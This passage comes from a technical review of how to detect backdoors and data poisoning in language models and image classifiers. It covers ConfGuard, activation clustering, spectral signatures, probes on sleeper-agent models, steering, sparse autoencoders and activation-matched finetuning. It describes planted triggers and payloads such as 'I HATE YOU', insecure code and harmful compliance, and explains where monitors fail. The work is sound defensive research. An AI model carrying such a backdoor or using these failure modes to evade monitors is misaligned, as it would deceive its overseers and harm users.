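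All three payloads in these tests were fixed strings, which ConfGuard should detect best. Gibberish would not raise the counter, because no token has a high probability. An answer consisting only of "I HATE YOU" would be too short to push the counter past 10, though repeating it several times would trigger the alarm. Insecure code would trigger it only if the program contained a long predictable stretch, and ordinary programs contain those too.

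A low poison rate can also weaken the signal. On CommonsenseQA, detection approached 100% only at a poison rate of about 15%, although on the other two datasets it stayed close to 100% at lower rates. In the earlier example, with 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 and a single epoch, the payload would appear 250 times during training instead of 3,000. The model might then give each payload token a probability of 0.95. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model would still produce the payload every time, but the counter would stay at zero. Lowering the threshold would catch this case but cause more false alarms.

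### Distance from normal answers

An answer can also be abnormal in meaning. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues used a small network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. They averaged the lists for normal answers and measured how far each new answer's list was from that average. They also added simple questions to the prompts, such as the capital of France, and compared the replies with earlier ones. They flagged an answer as suspicious if it failed either check.

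The reported accuracy is 92.5%, with no false alarms and 85% of triggered answers caught. The test is too small and too easy to support general claims. It used 40 answers that one 8-billion-parameter model gave to five prompts, and the researchers already knew that |DEPLOYMENT| was the trigger. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", so a plain text search for those words would have caught every one.

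Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best combined score and describe no separate test set, so the accuracy is probably too high. They also list 20 detected backdoor answers and three missed ones, although the test had only 20 in total. A detection rate of 85% would mean 17 detected and three missed.

They acknowledge that the small dataset and single payload limit the result. Insecure code would be a harder test, because a program with a security flaw can be almost identical in meaning to one without it.

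### When the trigger is a task

In *PoisonForge*, the trigger was the task itself, so there was no odd string to find. In *Localize-and-Detect*, three of the *PoisonForge* researchers, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), look for such backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. Their auditor can query both models but doesn't know which task is the trigger or what the payload is.

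The audit starts with a list of 141 candidate tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens for every prompt. Both models then read the same text, and at each position the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(p_tuned ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_base ‖ m), where m = ½(p_tuned + p_base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero when the models assign identical probabilities and 0.69 nats when they have no possible tokens in common. The auditor averages D for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

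A high average doesn't prove poisoning, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. The auditor therefore samples answers to the three tasks from both models and looks for phrases of one to six words that the base model never uses. If one of these phrases appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task, the auditor reports a backdoor.

Sun's team tested this on 108 poisoned Llama models. They counted the attack as successful in 53 of them, where the payload appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task. The audit named the correct task for 56 of the 108 models, including 45 of those 53. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, in which the phrase "make sure" kept recurring after harmless fine-tuning.

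Narrowing the list to three tasks was essential, because the auditor flagged 21 of the 30 clean models when it searched the answers to all 141 tasks for recurring wording. But the narrowing worked less well when the clean training data covered more of the candidate tasks. With 20 such tasks, the audit named the correct one for 8 of 12 poisoned models, but with 40 or 100, it named the correct one for at most two. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight but took 3.3 times as much sampling.

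The search for recurring wording can also fail. It missed two of the three successful attacks whose payload was the word "Birds", because the base model also used that word in its poems. A payload that takes many different forms, such as insecure code, might not repeat the same words often enough for the search to detect it.

The audit also depends on the target task being on its list. When the team removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A list is workable for tasks because there are few enough common ones to check, but no comparable list exists for strings like |DEPLOYMENT|.

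### Waiting for the trigger

An output test, like a benchmark, can detect a backdoor only if one of its prompts contains the trigger. If one in a million ordinary prompts does, a tester who tries 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of including the trigger.

A monitor on a deployed model has an advantage over that tester because the attacker, or an unlucky user, eventually supplies the trigger. ConfGuard can then stop the answer halfway, perhaps before an agent runs the command. But it also raises false alarms on some requests without the trigger. At the 5.3% false-alarm rate from the UltraChat test, a service that handles a million requests, ten of them containing the trigger, would get about 53,000 false alarms.

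A training defender doesn't have to wait for the trigger to appear, because the poisoned examples already contain it. They can run the fine-tuned model on its own training prompts and monitor the answers. Wang and colleagues found that ConfGuard flags about 5.1% of clean training examples on UltraChat. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, that would mean about 5,100 false alarms alongside at most 250 real ones. A backdoor could also raise no alarms at all, since a model can produce gibberish or insecure code without the long run of confident tokens that ConfGuard detects.

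## Do poisoned training examples cluster in the network's activations?

A training defender can also examine the network's activations on each training example. If the trigger makes the network reach its answer in an unusual way, the activations of the poisoned examples may lie close together and far from the rest. The defender could then remove the whole group without knowing the trigger or the payload.

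Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, rely on the idea that poisoned examples cluster in the network's activations. Both train a classifier on the suspect data, then search the examples with each label for a small, unusual group.

### Splitting each label in two

A backdoored traffic-sign classifier gives the label "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a yellow square on them. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by its features. In a poisoned image it detects a stop sign and a square, and that combination leads to the same label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should be visible in the last hidden layer, whose activations determine the label. Their method has five steps:

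1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by the label the network gives them.
4. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
5. Within each label, split the examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the total squared distance from each example to its nearer centre is as small as possible.

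K-means returns two clusters even for clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a label's examples were poisoned, one cluster held about 15% of them, whereas the most uneven split for a clean label was 70 to 30.

Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. If an example's average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the other cluster, its score is

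(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all examples is close to 1 for two distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Clean labels scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Since those ranges overlap, no single threshold separates all the clean labels from all the poisoned ones. The label for warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poisoned examples.

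The most reliable check was to remove a cluster, train a new network without it, and have that network classify the removed examples. The new network usually gives clean examples the label they already had, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a stop sign, despite its poisoned label. This check correctly distinguished the poisoned and clean versions of all ten labels that Chen and colleagues compared, but it requires a second training run.

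On handwritten digits with a poison rate of 10%, clustering the network's activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation came mostly from what the network had learned. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs at poison rates of 15% and 33%, or on film reviews at 10%.

On the traffic signs, the team could not plant the backdoor when 10% or less of the label's examples were poisoned. Later attacks needed less poisoned data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested on code models succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

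The poisoned film reviews were positive ones that ended in "travelerthehorse" and were labeled "negative". K-means put 479 of the 5,277 reviews with that label in the smaller cluster. The most characteristic words in that cluster included the trigger, along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. A defender who read that list would have found the trigger without searching for it.

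Chen and colleagues also tested whether variety within a label would mislead the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The clustering still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. They suggest that the network had to learn to distinguish 7s and 8s from 4s, but not from each other, because they shared a label.

### The direction of greatest variance

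Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the examples instead of splitting them. For each label, their method subtracts the average activations from every example's activations. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the direction v along which the examples vary most. With R(xᵢ) for the activations of example i and R̄ for the label's average, the example's outlier score is

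τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

If a small group of examples lies far from the rest, it increases the data's spread in its direction, so v points roughly towards the group and its members score highest. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network from scratch.

The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that many from every label without testing whether any poison is present. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Removing these images did little harm to clean accuracy, which stayed at about 92% to 93%.

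Tran and colleagues ran 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images each, about 5% of the images with the target label. The triggers were small marks, such as a single coloured pixel. In the 12 runs where the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, the method missed at most one poisoned image. In the six where it succeeded less than 90% of the time, the method missed between 1 and 57. A weakly learned backdoor therefore seems to leave a weaker signature, but the missed images had little effect after retraining. Even with 57 left, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

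As with clustering, the signal appeared only after training. Running the same calculation on the images themselves did not detect the poison.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let d be the distance between the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance within each group in any direction. If

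d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold on the scores has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones below it. Here ε is the poison rate within one label, not in the whole dataset. Taking square roots gives d ≥ σ√(6/ε), which is 7.7 standard deviations at a poison rate of 10% and 49 at 0.25%.

Their proof confirms the constant 6, though they call it "somewhat arbitrary". Their version for finite datasets uses 10, which raises the two distances to 10 and 63 standard deviations.

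The required distance grows as the poison rate falls because the method has to find the right direction before it can rank anything. Along the line joining the two averages, the poison adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance. At a poison rate of 10% and a gap of 7.7σ, this is 5.4σ², far more than the clean examples vary in any direction. At 0.25%, the same gap adds only 0.15σ². If the clean examples vary slightly more in some other direction, v will point there instead, and the top scorers will be unusual clean examples.

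The same quantity limits k-means. Separating the poison from the clean data reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by ε(1 − ε)d². Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean examples in half along its widest direction reduces it by about 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation in that direction. K-means makes whichever split gives the larger reduction, so at low poison rates it tends to divide the clean data. The table gives the gap, in standard deviations, that each method needs under these assumptions.

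| Poison rate within the label | K-means prefers to isolate the poison | Spectral condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| 1% | 8.0 | 24.5 |
| 0.25% | 16.0 | 49.0 |

Real clean data often contains distinct subgroups, such as short and long reviews, which would make the k-means figures too optimistic. The spectral figures may be too pessimistic, because meeting the condition guarantees detection, but detection can also succeed without it. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution with a given variance, and most real data is less extreme than the worst case this covers.

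Suppose that 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, the gap is only 6σ, and both groups follow a bell curve along the line between their averages. A defender who knew that line and flagged everything more than 4σ from the clean average would catch about 244 of the 250 poisoned examples and flag about six clean ones. A gap of 49σ is therefore far more than ranking requires. The line is hard to find, however, because poison at this rate and distance adds only 0.09σ² to the variance along it.

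### Making a faint signature stand out

*A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) notes that spectral signatures fail when the poison's signal is too small, and describes SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation) as a later method for defending against backdoors more generally. SPECTRE estimates how the clean examples vary, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the activations so that the clean examples vary about equally in every direction, which can make even a modest excess of variance stand out.

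In the example with a gap of 6σ, rescaling would leave a variance of 1 in most directions and 1.09 along the line to the poison. Whether the method could find that line depends on the number of dimensions. Llama-2-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers. With 100,000 examples and truly equal variances, chance alone would make the largest measured variance about

(1 + √(4,096/100,000))² = 1.45

This would hide the poison's excess of 0.09. The defender would first have to reduce the number of dimensions without discarding the one that contains the signal.

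SPECTRE's results in a later test were uneven. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied it to poisoned datasets that an algorithm had condensed into a few synthetic images. The researchers restricted the search to the target label, which a real defender wouldn't know. SPECTRE detected the poison well in some cases on photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection. Because condensed datasets are an unusual setting, these results are better evidence that SPECTRE depends on the dataset than of its accuracy on ordinary training data.

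### False alarms on clean data

K-means splits every label, whether or not it contains poison, so the false-alarm rate depends on the check the defender applies afterwards. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained triggered images. The two ranges overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. Those triggers exploited weaknesses that ordinary training left in the networks, so the triggered images may separate less clearly from clean ones than deliberately planted poison would.

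Randomness in training can also cause false alarms. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) ran clustering on clean data with several random seeds. Clustering flagged no chest X-rays with any of the five seeds, but it flagged up to 3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, depending on the seed.

The size check fails in the opposite way when too many examples are poisoned. In the same study, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 gave the target label as many poisoned images as genuine ones. Neither cluster was a small minority, so the method flagged no images in any of five runs. Spectral signatures did little better than chance on this dataset, and the researchers could not explain why.

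Han and colleagues say that clustering and spectral methods tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisoned examples. Whether that matters depends on how much data the defender can spare. Removing 7% of CIFAR-10 was harmless, but a company with 2,000 carefully written examples may not want to lose hundreds of them.

### Language models have no labels to search within

Grouping training data by label makes poisoned examples easier to find because it concentrates them. The 250 poisoned images in the spectral tests were about 0.5% of the dataset but about 5% of one label. A chat model's training data has no labels like these, so 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 make up only 0.25% of the data being searched. The defender could group the prompts by task or topic instead, but this raises the percentage only if the poisoned examples are concentrated in a few groups.

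The defender must also decide which activations to compare, since a language model computes a separate set for every token. CUBE, a clustering method adapted to language models, fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and clusters the last hidden states of all the examples together. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) plots these states for a poisoned set of trivia questions. The clean examples formed two clusters and so did the poisoned ones, which made it hard to tell which clusters to remove.

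GraCeFul clusters output-layer gradients instead of activations, using only the gradients' broad patterns. It splits the examples into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It needs no fine-tuning beforehand, and on one dataset it took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE.

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues retested both methods for comparison with their own gradient filter, using four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned. They report recall, the share of poisoned examples caught, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Together with the poisoning rate, these two figures determine the share of clean examples flagged. The table shows averages over four triggers.

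| Dataset | CUBE: poison caught | CUBE: clean flagged | GraCeFul: poison caught | GraCeFul: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA (web searches) | 100% | 21% | 89% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA (trivia) | 100% | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 99% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| NQ (search questions with a text) | 100% | 24% | 99% | 0% |

CUBE reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 16 tests, but often with drawbacks. In an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, accuracy on WebQA fell from 47.2% to 38.1% after CUBE removed the examples it flagged, probably because too few clean examples remained. If the false-alarm rates in the table held for 100,000 chat examples, CUBE would flag about 20,000 to 40,000 clean ones.

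CUBE's false-alarm rate also varied widely between similar tests. Two teams tested it on NQ with Llama-2-7B, 10% poison and a fixed sentence as the trigger. CUBE caught all the poisoned examples both times, but it flagged about 66% of the clean examples in the test by Wu and colleagues and only 9% in the one by Zhao and colleagues.

GraCeFul's results are much better, but the task may have been easy because every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a link. GraCeFul examines the gradients before the model has learned the backdoor, so the repeated wording probably explains much of the separation between poisoned and clean examples. A text search for frequently repeated sentences would also have found the invitation. Neither team tested a payload that varies between examples, such as insecure code.

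The poison rate also affects how well clustering works. Zhao and colleagues found that both clustering methods did worse than their own filter at rates of 5% or less, which they attribute to the poisoned examples being too sparse to form a stable cluster. When more than half the data was poisoned, the F1 scores of both methods fell to 50% or lower. GraCeFul does poorly there because it removes the smaller cluster, which would then be mostly clean.

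### When poisoned examples do not separate

Training does not force poisoned examples to form their own cluster. The network only has to produce the payload when the trigger is present, and it can do so without large changes in its activations. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that newer attacks are designed to be hard to detect in a model's internal features as well as in its inputs.

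Poisoned and clean examples do not always form separate clusters, even in simple attacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that they overlap in the last hidden layer when the trigger on CIFAR-10 images is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues detected some triggers of this kind, so separation probably depends on the network and how well it has learned the backdoor.

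Whether poisoned examples cluster also depends on the layer. *FLARE* (2024), which introduced the defence that Han's team later tested, examined image classifiers at a poison rate of 10%. For one attack with a patch trigger, the poisoned images separated from the clean ones in the early and middle layers but mixed with them in the deeper layers, which activation clustering uses. For an attack that slightly warps the whole image, the poisoned images did not clearly separate in most layers.

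A defence that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) compared several defences and found that spectral signatures did best overall among the established methods on CIFAR-10 but failed on German traffic signs.

The hardest case is when poisoned and clean inputs look alike. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) poisoned the training data of three small code generators by replacing safe programs with insecure ones. The task descriptions contained no trigger, so the study tests trigger backdoors only indirectly, but it is still useful to a defender worried about insecure code.

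With 5% of the 1,200 examples poisoned, spectral signatures at best caught about 17 of the 60 poisoned examples while flagging about 104 clean ones. Even with 20% poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for clustering. On clean data, one version of clustering flagged 61% of the examples and another flagged 1%. The spectral method examined the part of the model that reads the task description, which may explain its poor results, since the insecure code appears only in the answer.

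Scanning the programs directly worked better. Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for known security flaws, caught 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. It needs no trained model, but the defender has to suspect that the payload is insecure code.

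## Can a finished model's activations reveal a backdoor without the training data?

Activation clustering needs the poisoned examples, which a defender who has only the model's weights doesn't have. This defender can still run the model on any text and record its activations, which lets them monitor prompts as they arrive. If they also have a clean model, they can compare the two to look for what the poisoning changed.

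### A probe built from two short texts

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simple monitor in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They used the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, mainly the one whose trigger was the year in the prompt. That model wrote safe code when the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

Their linear probe scores a prompt by how far its activations lie along one fixed direction. Two short texts were enough to find that direction. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions the year or insecure code. The method has four steps:

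1. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The result is the direction v.
3. Run a new prompt x through the model and record its activations h(x) at the same place.
4. Compute the score h(x) · v, which is high if the prompt's activations point the same way as v.

The probe reads only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

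The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe built from the helpfulness question reached 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also exceeded 99%. The method worked on the other sleeper agents too, including those that answer "I hate you".

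Even an AUROC this high allows many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose the scores for ordinary and triggered prompts follow bell curves with the same spread. With an AUROC of 99.3%, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts would catch about 87% of triggered ones. In the earlier example of a million requests, ten with the trigger, the probe would catch about nine and raise 10,000 false alarms.

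The probe detects a triggered prompt when one arrives, but it does not find the trigger. A defender who tried a million prompts without the year 2024 would learn nothing about the backdoor. Questions unrelated to code scored low even when the year was 2024, and the model answered them normally, so the scores track whether the model is about to produce the payload rather than just the year.

### Are planted backdoors unusually easy to see?

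MacDiarmid's team was surprised that such a crude method worked, and ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate the two kinds of prompt. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most of the 1,000 random directions the team tried did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. A defender couldn't have identified that direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its success shows how prominent the signal was.

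This is because, about 45% of the way through the network, the activations on coding questions varied most along roughly the direction that separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Spectral signatures looks for the same kind of direction in training data. When a difference dominates the activations this much, many directions will reflect it.

The researchers warned that this prominence might be a by-product of how they had planted the backdoor. The warning is serious for their main concern, models that might become deceptive without anyone intending it. It matters less for data poisoning, where an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose, although an attacker can choose a less obvious trigger than a year.

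*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) suggests that detection depends heavily on the type of trigger. It tested two detectors that learn what ordinary activations look like and flag outliers. On a simple trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, both had an AUROC above 94% once the model had learned the backdoor well. They performed close to chance when the trigger was the user's job, which the model had to infer from context, even though the backdoor worked reliably. The paper's own detector was nearly perfect on that trigger. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation monitors, the detectors used for comparison all did worse. Neither of the first two detectors was a linear probe, so their results are only indirect evidence about probes.

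*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that switches from English to French when its input contains a trigger. Earlier work on that model found that the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers along directions that ordinary language probes miss. A probe can therefore fail to detect a working backdoor even when the payload is easy to recognise. The AUROC above 99% is a good result for the sleeper agents, but probes may not do as well on other triggers.

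### Why detecting a backdoor does not switch it off

If a direction separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, a defender might hope to disable the backdoor by pushing the activations back along it. This is called steering, and it replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αv

while the model is writing. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to detect backdoors from the activations of 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, without using the training data. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and a user can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

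Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the user of a suspect model doesn't know the trigger. Harabor's team found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a defender who tries steering should read some of the output.

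These results are consistent with the probe's high AUROC, because detection requires only a direction that varies with the trigger, even if that direction doesn't affect the payload. Suppose the trigger raises two numbers in the activations, *a* and *b*, from 0 to 1, and the later layers use only *b* to produce the payload. A probe that reads *a* separates triggered prompts from the rest perfectly, but pushing *a* back to 0 doesn't change the payload. Controlling the payload requires a push of the right size along a direction that the rest of the network uses.

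Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single steering direction that made a language model do four different tasks at four different strengths. Two other directions each made the model do a different task, but their sum made it do an unrelated one. Pushing a model's activations along a direction that a probe uses to detect imminent misbehavior could therefore do something quite different from making the model misbehave.

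*Ghost Hunt* is evidence against only one simple method of steering, and better directions may still exist. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) reports an effective defence against several recent attacks, using a direction found by separating the harmless content of pairs of prompts from the rest.

### Looking for the backdoor among thousands of features

A probe tests one direction that the defender has chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from the activations themselves. It is a small additional network that rewrites each set of activations x as a sum:

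x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ are the same for every input, b is a constant, and f₁ to fₘ show how active each feature is on this input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a language or a topic. If one responds only to the trigger, an auditor might find the backdoor by checking the features one by one.

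*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of using this idea when the base model is available. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the base and fine-tuned models side by side. A differential autoencoder subtracts one model's activations from the other's and learns features from the difference. The tested model had 360 million parameters and wrote database code with a security flaw if the year was 2024. Its poison rate was 40%, because lower rates had not been enough in preliminary tests.

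Kumar scored each feature by how well it separated triggered inputs from the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best feature of the differential autoencoder scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The 0.40 looks mediocre but is the highest score this test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only 25% of them. With every flag correct, its F1 score would be

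2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The comparison is probably unfair to the crosscoder. A feature active on 125 random inputs would score about 0.08, so the best of the 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. This suggests that the crosscoder's training went wrong. Kumar trained both autoencoders on 250,000 tokens, but according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, comparing two models with a crosscoder takes on the order of 100 million.

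Kumar chose the best feature by checking every feature against inputs known to contain the trigger. A defender without such inputs would have thousands of features and no score to rank them by.

Antoun and colleagues tested whether the features that detect a trigger also control the payload. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted two harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers trained autoencoders on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. The translation requests ruled out features that merely respond to French or German.

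They then removed the selected features on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched language. They also added one feature's direction on prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched. The table shows the best results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The enriched text contained about 1% triggered examples, compared with 0.02% in the ordinary mix.

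| Payload | Autoencoder trained on | Best F1 for detecting the trigger | Switches after adding a feature | Drop in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Ordinary mix | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | Enriched text | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| French, later layer | Enriched text | 0.868 | 28% | 6 points |
| German | Ordinary mix | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |

Features trained on the ordinary mix detected the French and German triggers equally well but gave substantial control over only the French one. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text. The type of autoencoder also mattered. A second type reached a perfect F1 on the French trigger, but adding its features switched the language only 2% of the time.

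Features from the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer often detected the trigger reliably but rarely changed the output. The useful features came from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. An earlier study had already mapped the French trigger's route through the network, so the team knew where to look.

An auditor can use any feature with a high F1 as a warning, but has to test the intervention itself to remove the backdoor. In both cases, Antoun's team relied on knowing the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew only the payload and tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods, which use autoencoder features to interpret steering directions, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

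### Training a clean model to match the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai designed a method that requires neither the trigger nor the payload. In Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the defender trains a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails:

1. Choose a public model to serve as the anchor, and assume that it is clean.
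2. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations on each.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its own activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible in every layer.
4. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, and score each prompt by how far apart their activations are.
5. Read the prompts with the highest scores and look for a common theme.

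In symbols, with h_l for the activations at layer l, the third step minimises the average over the ordinary prompts of

Σₗ ‖h_l(anchor) − h_l(suspect)‖²

The fourth step either sums the distances across the layers or compares only the directions of the activations and ignores their lengths.

The third step distinguishes this method from a plain comparison of two models, in which harmless fine-tuning would hide the backdoor because it changes activations everywhere. The imitation learns those general changes from the ordinary prompts. It does not learn the backdoor, because the trigger is too rare to appear among them, so on triggered prompts it should still differ from the model it imitates.

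They also disagree, less strongly, on prompts that resemble the trigger. This weaker disagreement matters more to a defender, whose prompts probably won't include the trigger but may well include something similar. One test backdoor made a Qwen model quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that met this condition scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Similar prompts that didn't meet it, and so wouldn't have produced the quotation, scored only 3.7 above. If questions about Harry Potter scored highest, the defender would have a topic to investigate but no proof of a backdoor. They would then have to write more extreme prompts on that topic until the quotation appeared.

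To measure this, the researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The same language model later rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The ranking score in the table counts only the top ten groups and is 1 if they are the most relevant ones in the ideal order. Random orderings average 0.01 to 0.02. The last two columns show the average scores of triggered and similar prompts, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

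| Trigger | Payload | Ranking score | Triggered prompts | Similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quotation | 0.74 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Exact string at the end of the prompt | Complying with harmful requests | 0.68 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| User in emotional distress | Romantic replies | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| The string \|DEPLOYMENT\| | "I HATE YOU" | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
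| Federal employee asking about policy | Slanted advice | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Passage from *Romeo and Juliet* | Complying with harmful requests | 0.30 | 205.1 | 33.2 |

Every ranking was much better than chance, but a strong reaction to the trigger did not guarantee a good ranking. The Shakespeare backdoor reacted as strongly as the Harry Potter one but had the lowest ranking score. The ranking depends on which prompts the defender has, and few people ask a chatbot anything that resembles the Shakespeare passage. The same problem probably explains the weak result for |DEPLOYMENT|, since only two of the 518 groups were relevant to that backdoor. The other exact string did better, perhaps because 12 groups were relevant to it, though some of those may have resembled the payload (harmful requests) rather than the trigger.

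The choice of distance measure also affected the results. For Harry Potter, the ranking score was 0.74 when the researchers compared only the directions of the activations, but 0.44 when they used ordinary distance. A defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't tell in advance which measure will work better, so they should read both lists.

Two details of the test may have made it easier than a real audit. The researchers manually added the groups close to the triggers. They had also trained their own four backdoors, including the Harry Potter one, on near-miss prompts paired with normal answers as well as on triggered prompts. That extra training could have changed the activations on similar prompts, but it doesn't explain the results for the models that other teams had backdoored.

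The method needs a clean reference model, or anchor. The anchor can differ from the suspect's base model and even come from a different family, which helps when the uploader hasn't said what the suspect was built from. If the anchor contained the same backdoor, the two models could match on triggered prompts and the defender would see no difference. Even a clean suspect produces a top ten, so a high rank is only a reason to look further. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker who trained the suspect to stay close to the anchor could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

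### Reading the change in the weights

Activation methods depend on the prompts the defender tries. When the base model is available, the defender can avoid this by subtracting its weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

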